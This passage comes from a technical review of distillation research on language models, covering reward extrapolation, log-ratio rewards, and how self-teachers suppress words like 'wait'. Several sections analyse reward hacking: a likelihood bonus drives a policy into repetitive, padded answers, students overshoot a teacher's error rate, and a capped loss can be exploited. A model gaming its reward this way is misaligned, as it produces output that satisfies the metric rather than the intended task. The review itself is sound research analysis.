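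The derivation is only approximate here, because the experimenters trained their teachers with a KL coefficient of zero. The mathematics results are consistent with the student continuing an improvement that the teacher's training left unfinished. The student's lead over the teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 when the teacher trained for longer, but in code it grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the first mathematics teacher only to 46.9, below the student's score.

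### When the extra weight hurts

The reference model cancels out at λ = 1, but above that it determines what the student exaggerates. If the teacher is a larger model and the reference is the starting student, the log-ratio mixes what the teacher learned in reinforcement learning with every other difference between the models. *Learning beyond Teacher* recommends using the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the reference, if it is available. This choice improved results at λ = 1.25 in both subjects when the 4-billion-parameter teachers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

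Two papers from November 2026 tested λ = 1.25 on other pairs of models. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, and *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) averaged it over three.

| Teacher | Student | Reference model | Benchmarks | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | starting student | 6 | 42.87 | 47.08 |
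| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | starting student | 6 | 43.15 | 44.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | starting student | 6 | 62.79 | 67.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | starting student | 6 | 65.74 | 67.04 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Qwen3-1.7B | starting student | 6 | 50.65 | 44.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Base | teacher's base model | 3 | 27.57 | 32.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | teacher's base model | 3 | 14.22 | 20.02 |
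| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base | starting student | 3 | 38.91 | 33.78 |

The larger weight helped in six cases and hurt in two. In both cases where it hurt, the reference was the starting student, and the worse of the two used the only teacher from another model family. One would expect this if the log-ratio contained more of the teacher's habits and less of its skill, but two cases can't establish that.

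Fang, Zhong and colleagues also measured where the teacher and the starting student differ. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of the log-ratio was 1.226 for style tokens, such as "let's", "finally" and Markdown formatting, and 0.347 for mathematical tokens, meaning numbers, operators and mathematical terms. Since the starting student was also the reference, λ = 1.25 initially adds 3.5 times as much extra reward or penalty to a typical style token as to a mathematical one.

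Even so, their runs at λ = 1.25 lasted 1,088 updates. In the run they tracked in detail, with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and the smallest student, mean length over the last 20 rounds was about 5,250 tokens, compared with 4,730 at λ = 1. The average entropy of the student's next-token choices was almost the same, at 0.322 compared with 0.323. Entropy should have dropped clearly if the policy was narrowing to a few high-ratio tokens.

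### Longer answers at larger weights

*Learning beyond Teacher* suggests that responses grow longer when λ exceeds 1 because implicit rewards have a length bias. But the bias that Yang and colleagues described comes from adding up log-ratios over a response, which this algorithm doesn't do. A simpler explanation is that the teacher is less likely to stop than the reference model, and extrapolation exaggerates this difference. If the reference model stops with probability 2% at each opportunity and the teacher with probability 1%, they continue for an average of 50 and 100 opportunities, respectively. The optimal policy continues for about 119 at λ = 1.25 and 142 at λ = 1.5. The same difference would also explain why length rose steadily between λ = 0 and λ = 1.

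Fang, Wang and Pei propose another cause. Extrapolation may amplify overestimated scores for tokens the teacher rarely predicts, and some of those tokens may prolong or repeat the reasoning. They prove that a fixed λ can put substantial probability on such tokens even when the scores are accurate on average, but they don't check whether this happened in any run.

The limit on answer length also affects how harmful a large weight appears. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mathematics set-up with a smaller student and weights up to 2. Larger weights lowered accuracy when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, as in the original evaluation, but raised it when the limit was 32,000, because more of the longer answers could finish. Truncated answers may therefore explain some of the decline that *Learning beyond Teacher* reported at λ = 1.5.

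### Limiting extreme log-ratios

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, blame the instability at large weights on extreme peaks in the log-ratio at single tokens. They neither measure how large or common these peaks are nor list the tokens on which they fall. Their evidence is indirect and comes from adjusting λ token by token:

λ_t = 1 + γ q_t

Here γ is a budget between 0 and 1 for the whole batch, and q_t measures how closely the student and teacher agree on the token. The formula for q_t is exp(−(e^x − x − 1)/0.007), where x is log π_T − log π_S. So q_t drops from 1 when they agree exactly to about 0.51 when the teacher gives the token 10% more probability than the student, and to practically zero when the teacher gives it 65% more.

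The student starts as the reference model, so a token with a large log-ratio gets no extra reward at first. The extra reward appears once the student has nearly caught up with the teacher and disappears if the student goes far past it. In the three-token example, a constant λ of 2 would raise C from 2% to 29%, while this rule with γ = 1 would stop the increase at about 2.4%. The rule therefore works more as a tight limit on overshooting the teacher than as a test of whether a reward is reliable.

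In mathematics, REOPD scored 47.66%, compared with 46.28% for ordinary distillation (λ = 1) and 47.47% for a constant λ of 1.25. The 0.19-point lead over 1.25 is too small to mean much, because an ablation that also kept λ at 1 scored 46.48%, which is 0.20 points above the other run of the same method. In code, REOPD scored 63.45%, compared with 62.55% at λ = 1, 61.72% at 1.25 and a slightly better 63.60% at a constant 1.5.

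Removing q_t while keeping the adjustable budget had a much larger effect, lowering mathematics accuracy to 43.39%. This run could apply a weight of up to 2 to every token. Adding q_t at a fixed λ of 1.25 raised accuracy by only 0.19 points, so q_t seems to matter mainly at large weights. But q_t reduces the extra reward wherever the student and teacher disagree, including on common tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, so the ablation can't establish that rare, high-reward tokens caused the drop in accuracy. A large constant weight also didn't always reduce accuracy. With separate teachers for mathematics and code, 1.75 tied with 1.25 for the best mathematics result of any constant weight.

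An ablation by Fang, Wang and Pei used a far larger weight. Their method trains the student towards a target built from the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position, and a limit on KL divergence keeps the target near the teacher. Without that limit, their settings amount to λ = 20, which would usually put almost all the target's probability on one token. The student averaged 43.30% without the limit, compared with 47.19% with it and 34.22% without any extrapolation. Removing the limit lowered the score but didn't cause a collapse, perhaps because most of the vocabulary could never gain probability.

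### Paying for likelihood alone

An experiment from October 2026 shows what happens when the reward contains a single model's likelihood instead of a ratio. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer requests with checkable constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program rewarded satisfied constraints. In one version, any response with a positive score from the program also received a bonus of

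0.1 · exp( average log-likelihood per token )

computed by the frozen starting model from the request without its constraints. Their own method, CALIF, instead pays a fixed bonus when the likelihood falls within a range set by two of the starting model's responses, one written with the constraints and one without. Above that range, the response gets no reward at all. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10.

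| Training reward | Constraints satisfied | Rated quality | Mean log-likelihood | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The likelihood bonus led the policy to repeat itself. The share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell to 0.177, from 0.713 for the starting model. A response at the original average likelihood would earn a bonus of about 0.022, and one at the final average about 0.051, so a difference of about 0.03 was enough to cause this large change in behavior. The policy trained with GRPO, which normally divides rewards by their spread within a group of responses. This would enlarge a small difference in the bonus whenever all the responses in a group satisfied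 the constraints equally well.

Under a log-ratio reward, a repeated phrase earns about zero because both models predict it almost perfectly. Without the denominator, the reward is one model's log-probability. Its maximum is zero, since probabilities can't exceed 1, so the same phrase now earns nearly the highest possible reward. The exploit therefore shifts from text to which the two models assign different probabilities to text that one model predicts easily.

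Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens explains why the responses also became longer. A sum would favour short answers because every token adds a negative amount, but an average rises when a response is padded with predictable tokens. For example, adding 1,192 tokens that average −0.35 to 485 tokens that average −1.50 would raise the overall average from −1.50 to −0.68, which matches the change in length and likelihood that Yoon and colleagues observed.

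Low reference likelihood after training isn't enough to identify this exploit, because a policy can learn to write text that is very unlikely under its starting model without a log-ratio reward. In the run with only the constraint reward, mean log-likelihood fell to −5.91, although that reward contained no likelihood or log-ratio. In one example, the policy answered a request to explain a piece of code with the single word "config".

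### Have policies exploited low reference likelihood?

Li and colleagues provide the best test because they knew how often each model made a particular choice. They fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers. They then trained the students for 42 updates at λ = 1 or λ = 1.4, with the starting student as the reference. The table shows how often the students made the error. The last column is the rate the optimum formula gives for λ = 1.4, treating the error as a choice between two options.

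| Student | Teacher | At the start | After λ = 1 | After λ = 1.4 | Formula, λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 19.4% | 0% | under 0.05% | 0% | over 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, already makes the error | 19.4% | 1.3% | 21.1% | 49.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, makes it more often | 19.4% | 3.8% | 20.3% | 38.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, already makes the error | 22.0% | 2.0% | 19.9% | 40.9% | 45% |

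At λ = 1, the students that already made the error ended close to the teacher's rate. At λ = 1.4, they made it about twice as often as the teacher. Of the two modified Qwen3-1.7B students, the one that started with the lower error rate ended with the higher one. Both had the same teacher, so the difference comes from the predicted reward for tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

The unmodified student didn't learn the error, even though the formula's target puts most of its probability there. As with token C, the expected update to a choice is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) makes the same point about whole responses: the student hardly ever samples the text with the largest positive log-ratios, but it constantly samples text with large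 negative ones.

Rarity delays the exploit but doesn't always prevent it. At λ = 1, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned the error within 210 updates. At λ = 1.4, one run with Qwen3.5-0.8B learned it within 42 updates, and the averages imply that its error rate reached at least 70%, compared with the teacher's 22%. Correcting a common error can also lead a student to a rare one. Li and colleagues trained a student that often ran past the end of the list and never stopped early. Correcting the overrun raised its rate of early stopping to 9.0% at λ = 1 and 94.6% at λ = 1.4.

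In an ablation that takes this incentive to an extreme, Fang, Zhong and colleagues rewarded a student with the log-ratio of its own current probability to that of its pretrained base model, minus the average at each position, with no teacher, verifier or KL penalty. They prove that this update locally increases the student's KL divergence from the base model. After 180 rounds, the student's responses averaged six tokens, and all 10,560 of its answers in the final test were wrong. When they kept only the updates whose direction a frozen teacher supported, the student averaged 52.64% on the six benchmarks. In the collapsed run, the numerator was refreshed every round without any outside check, so the student's own drift fed back into the reward.

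The divergence can grow because the base model assigns the text a lower probability or because the student becomes more certain. The paper doesn't report the base model's likelihoods, but the student's entropy rose from 0.25 to 2.14 during the first 60 rounds, so the student was becoming less certain. If the divergence also rose, as the proof suggests, the base model's average log-likelihood must have fallen by more than about 1.9 per token.

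In a controlled test, policies exploited low reference likelihood by about the predicted amount, on a choice they already sampled. Whether this happens in ordinary training on mathematics, code or chat remains untested. The studies that raised λ in those settings didn't compare how often the student and teacher used particular tokens, and the longer answers or lower accuracy at large weights have other plausible causes. The best-documented collapses in distillation, studied by Cui and colleagues, don't settle the question either. Training amplified pathological responses that were rare under the starting student, but those runs used ordinary distillation, which gives no extra weight to low reference likelihood. Most of the studies that raised λ used 1.25, where the formula predicts only modest overshooting. Measuring it would require token counts from the student and teacher on the same text.

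## Words that gain and lose reward under a self-teacher

Self-distillation provides the most detailed measurements of how a log-ratio reward affects particular words. The self-teacher is a copy of the student that is also given the solution, so a token's log-ratio is the log of its probability with the solution in context divided by its probability without it. Both copies start with the same weights, so at the start of training any difference between their probabilities comes from the solution. The teacher already has the solution, so it gives "wait" and "maybe" less probability than the student, which is still working toward an answer, and these words get a negative log-ratio.

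The change is easy to see when the informed model writes answers itself. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help on 100 problems that it usually got wrong. They then counted ten epistemic markers in its answers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

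| What the model read besides the problem | Correct | Mean length | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| a solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| an answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| the full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The write-up alone greatly improved accuracy but hardly changed the style. Most expressions of doubt disappeared only when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

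### Divergence at single words

Kim and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between student and self-teacher wherever the student had written a marker. The average over 1,642 common tokens was 0.076. The most frequent form of "Wait" had 1.9 times that divergence, "maybe" 2.3 times, and one form of "Hmm" 6.8 times. (Tokenizers store a word separately with and without a capital letter or a leading space, so each marker has several forms.)

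KL divergence is never negative, so these figures don't show whether the teacher made the words more or less likely. Markers also tend to occur where the model is unsure what to write next, which leaves more room for two distributions to differ. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the most uncertain fifth of positions accounted for 47.9% of the divergence in reasoning models, so divergence at these positions was about 2.4 times the average. For the markers in Kim and colleagues' list, weighted by frequency, it was about 2.3 times the average. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that most markers diverge about as much as other uncertain positions do, with "Hmm" a clear exception.

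Kim and colleagues then trained students with SDPO, which reduces the divergence between the student's and the self-teacher's distributions. The loss is closely related to the log-ratio reward, but it compares many possible tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one. The other self-distillation runs in this section use similar losses.

When trained with a fixed self-teacher that could see the full solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its initial accuracy on AIME 2024. The loss was 12.1% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. All three students wrote shorter responses. Training on verdicts instead raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 9.2 after SDPO and 24.4 after training on verdicts.

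Accuracy didn't always fall when models used fewer markers. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B improved from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023 while its responses shrank by about half, although it fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024. In chemistry, SDPO shortened responses and raised accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow chemistry set, whose 2,400 questions cover six types of problem, so a student can learn each type and has less need to check its work.

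To test whether losing the markers causes the damage, they trained a student on verdicts but set the advantage of every marker to −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is the best causal evidence in these studies, but frequently penalizing any set of common words might also disrupt a model. Only a run that penalized equally common ordinary words could rule that out. Their claim that training targets markers selectively also lacks a comparison with equally common words. Under SDPO the average marker appeared about 12 fewer times per response, while the average word in the vocabulary changed by less than one, but most words in the vocabulary are too rare to have fallen by 12.

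### Self-correction in right and wrong answers

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) scored rollouts from a student, Qwen3-1.7B, using a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, with and without the solution. In a rollout that ended with a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution gave "But" and "wait" log-ratios of −1.96 and −4.97. In one that ended correctly, it gave "Maybe" −1.64 and "but" −12.70, which means the student's probability for "but" was about 330,000 times the teacher's. Without the solution, the teacher supported this kind of self-correction.

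The log-ratio can therefore penalize a student for noticing a problem even when doing so leads to the right answer. These values come from three short passages chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The results of training are more systematic:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Markers, share of tokens | "wait" per 1,000 tokens | "hmm" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
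| Before training | 1.080% | 3.85 | 1.45 | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B teacher, problem only | 1.074% | 3.79 | 1.68 | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B teacher, with solution | 0.850% | 2.54 | 1.11 | 35.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the teacher saw the solution, so the solution accounts for both the drop in markers and the lost accuracy. Neither row uses a self-teacher. With one, Qwen3-1.7B did even worse, at 30.8%, and all five thinking models that Kaur and colleagues tested lost between 0.8 and 6.4 points.

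The effect of a self-teacher on markers was smaller. Across the five models, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, hedges such as "maybe" from 3.79 to 3.62, and words for backtracking, including "wait", from 6.45 to 6.29. The fall in backtracking words depends on the averaging method. Kaur and colleagues averaged the rates of individual responses. Dividing the average number of backtracking words by the average response length instead gives a slight rise, from 6.40 per 1,000 tokens before training to 6.54 after. The average response contained 19% fewer backtracking words mainly because it was 21% shorter.

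The students lost accuracy mostly at limits above 32,000 tokens, where the original models gained from longer reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as before training or better, because they finished sooner. Kaur and colleagues caution that their measurements don't establish that suppressing self-correction caused the loss.

### Changing what the teacher reads

Later audits confirm that self-teachers penalize these words, but cast doubt on how much the penalty matters. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the extra information for each problem, all with the same final answer but with anything from no reasoning to a complete trace. With every version, the self-teacher on average lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in Qwen3-1.7B's responses.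 This is much stronger evidence that the words lose reward than a few chosen passages could provide, because the measurement covered responses to 512 problems and used a true self-teacher.

The penalty on self-correction appeared in both short direct answers and long responses written in thinking mode. Training on the short answers raised accuracy by 3.1 points with a polished solution and by 1.8 points with no reference, but training on the long responses lowered it. The penalty alone therefore can't explain when self-distillation fails.

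Zhang and colleagues also removed the loss wherever the student had written a marker. Marker use rose by only 0.3–0.4%, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points, within the margin of error. But they ran this test on short answers, where training was already helping. The loss also compares whole distributions, so it could still lower the probability of "wait" at positions where the student had written something else. Removing the loss at markers in long thinking responses would better test Kaur and colleagues' explanation.

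In Zhang and colleagues' data, the self-teacher's scores did not consistently reflect correctness. When the teacher read the full trace, right answers scored better than wrong answers to the same problem if the answers were short, but the order reversed for long ones. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether wrong responses diverge more from the teacher than right ones do. In most settings, divergence distinguished wrong responses from right ones little better than chance.

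The teacher judges responses poorly even though it can use the solution to solve problems. Qiu and Agarwal's self-teachers, once they could read the solution, solved 41–64% of the problems that a Qwen3 model had failed in all 12 attempts. But when asked whether a partial response was still correct, the same teachers caught only 13–26% of the ones that contained an error.

The sharpest disagreement is about length. Li and colleagues varied whether the student and the self-teacher used thinking mode during training, and averaged the results over three sizes of Qwen3. In the table, each student uses the same mode in training and evaluation.

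| Student | Self-teacher | Accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| thinking | thinking | 53.5% → 50.7% | 18,013 → 21,250 |
| thinking | not thinking | 53.5% → 36.6% | 18,013 → 13,291 |
| not thinking | thinking | 15.8% → 19.6% | 5,510 → 14,093 |
| not thinking | not thinking | 15.8% → 15.2% | 5,510 → 13,634 |

Responses became longer in three of the four settings. The change in the use of "wait" depended on whether the teacher was in thinking mode. Before training, 31.6% of Qwen3-4B's non-thinking responses contained the word. Training with a thinking teacher raised this to 47.0%, and training with a non-thinking teacher lowered it to 18.2%, although both teachers were given the solution.

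Li and colleagues' results probably conflict with Kim and colleagues' partly because their teachers had different inputs. Li and colleagues' teacher was normally given a short solution without its reasoning, which barely changed the style of the answers in the first table. Its prompt also encouraged it to try different approaches and to backtrack. When Li and colleagues added the reasoning trace, the trained Qwen3-1.7B wrote 18,600 tokens on average instead of 22,400, and its accuracy was 30.8% instead of 35.3%. This fits the earlier finding that fuller information leads to shorter and less accurate responses. The prompt may matter less, because when Kim and colleagues prompted their teacher to express more uncertainty, the markers in its own answers more than tripled, but the student still lost much of its accuracy.

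Whether the extra information was correct made surprisingly little difference. Qwen3-1.7B reached 39.9% when its teacher was given correct answers, and 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. Qiu and Agarwal found that non-thinking students did better with a thinking teacher that saw only the problem than with one that also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. Much of these students' improvement apparently came from learning to think at length, which the teacher could pass on without a solution.

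### Exploitation or a flawed target

A student that stops writing "wait" may simply be minimizing its loss. Suppose a solution could use method A or method B, and the student can't tell from the problem which is right. A teacher that has read a solution using A gives A a probability of 0.98, B 0.01 and "wait" 0.01. A teacher that has read a solution using B swaps the probabilities of A and B. The student can't see the solution, so it can only compromise between the two teachers. If the loss is the divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, the best compromise is the average, which gives each method 49.5% and "wait" 1%. If the divergence is taken the other way, "wait" gets about 5%. In either case the student usually commits to a method at once and chooses wrongly about half the time, although stopping to check might have shown which method was right.

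Each teacher's prediction in this example is sensible for a model that has the solution. The problem is training a student without the solution to make the same predictions. This is not reward hacking in the sense of finding text that the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

The test proposed earlier for overshooting, which compares word rates on the same text, would help separate the two explanations, because a faithful student's use of "wait" should level off at the average rate of its informed teachers. None of these studies reports this comparison for trained students. The nearest evidence favours faithful learning. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model used 95% fewer markers when it had read the full solution, while SDPO cut the student's expressions of uncertainty by 57%. The two counts used different methods, but they give no sign that the student overshot.

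Kaur and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With the solution available, their teachers wrote much shorter answers and solved at least as many problems. The students learned to write short answers but didn't gain the teachers' accuracy, as one would expect if they were copying the style of a better-informed writer.

Changing the target can repair the damage without changing the teacher's weights. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the model's predictions from the problem alone. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 55.8% before training, 52.4% after training with the usual target, and 58.5% after training with the purified one. Both runs used the same loss function, so the usual target caused the drop.

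Some of Li and colleagues' students, however, moved away from their frozen teachers. With rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens, the divergence on the student's own text was higher in the last ten updates than in the first ten for eight of ten models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 0.142 to 0.336. A change in what the student wrote could explain some of this increase, but the loss may also be responsible. A KL divergence sums the term π_T log(π_T/π_S) over every word in the vocabulary, and Li and colleagues capped each term at 0.05 before adding them up.

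The cap can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the student gives "wait" and "so" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives "wait" 0.05 and "so" 0.95. The exact divergence is about 0.49, with "so" contributing 0.61 and "wait" contributing −0.12, and it falls if the student writes "so" more often. The cap holds the term for "so" at 0.05 even when the student's probability changes slightly. Only the term for "wait" still changes, and it falls when the student writes "wait" more often. The update therefore makes "wait" more likely, even though the teacher gives it a low probability. When the two models' probabilities are close, no term reaches the cap and the update works as intended.

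Li and colleagues' capped loss became negative, which an exact KL divergence can't do. If the cap drove their students away from the teacher, the students would be exploiting the loss formula rather than the self-teacher's judgement. The cap might also help explain why the students' responses grew longer, since Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues used a different divergence. But it can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because when Qiu and Agarwal removed the cap in a run with one random seed, accuracy still ended below its starting point.

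The most extreme response in these studies came from a version of Qwen3-1.7B that Li and colleagues had briefly fine-tuned on reasoning. After 100 updates with a frozen self-teacher, the model's average accuracy on four competitions fell from 7.1% to 0.3%, and it wrote "Hmm." 15,134 times in one response. The cause is unknown without log-ratios for the first few repetitions. "Hmm" had the largest divergence in Kim and colleagues' list, which is consistent with a reward hack, but training rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens, so training could have scored only the start of such a loop.

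### Self-teachers that move with the student

Most of these experiments used a self-teacher with fixed weights. The original SDPO instead moves the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the student's after every update. Kim and colleagues compared the two versions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Response length fell more sharply and accuracy dropped further with the moving teacher.

They attribute this to a feedback loop, which a simple calculation makes plausible. Suppose reading the solution always lowers the log-odds of "wait" by 1, and the student initially writes it 20% of the time at a particular point in its reasoning. With a fixed teacher, the target is 8.4%, and the student can stop changing once it gets there. If the teacher then takes on the student's weights, reading the solution lowers the log-odds by another 1, and the target falls again. After five rounds in total, the target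 is 0.17%. In a real model, the effect of the solution would probably change during training, but with a moving teacher there is no set level at which the decline has to stop.

Both this self-teacher and PRIME's reward model are updated online, but only PRIME's model is trained on whether the new rollouts were correct. The self-teacher's updates copy the student's changes whether they helped or not, so if the student stops using a useful word, the teacher becomes less likely to use it too. SDPO uses a verifier to select the correct earlier answer that the teacher reads, but it doesn't use verdicts on the new rollouts to correct the teacher's weights.

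Kim and colleagues' comparison is therefore evidence against updating a reward model without correcting it, but it provides little evidence about the kind of update that PRIME uses. A direct test would be to retrain a self-teacher on outcome labels and compare it with a fixed one and a moving one. When Kim and colleagues trained on verdicts alone, markers became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and less common in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which suggests that outcome labels don't push markers in a single direction. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose slightly for the DeepSeek model and stayed about the same for Qwen3-8B.
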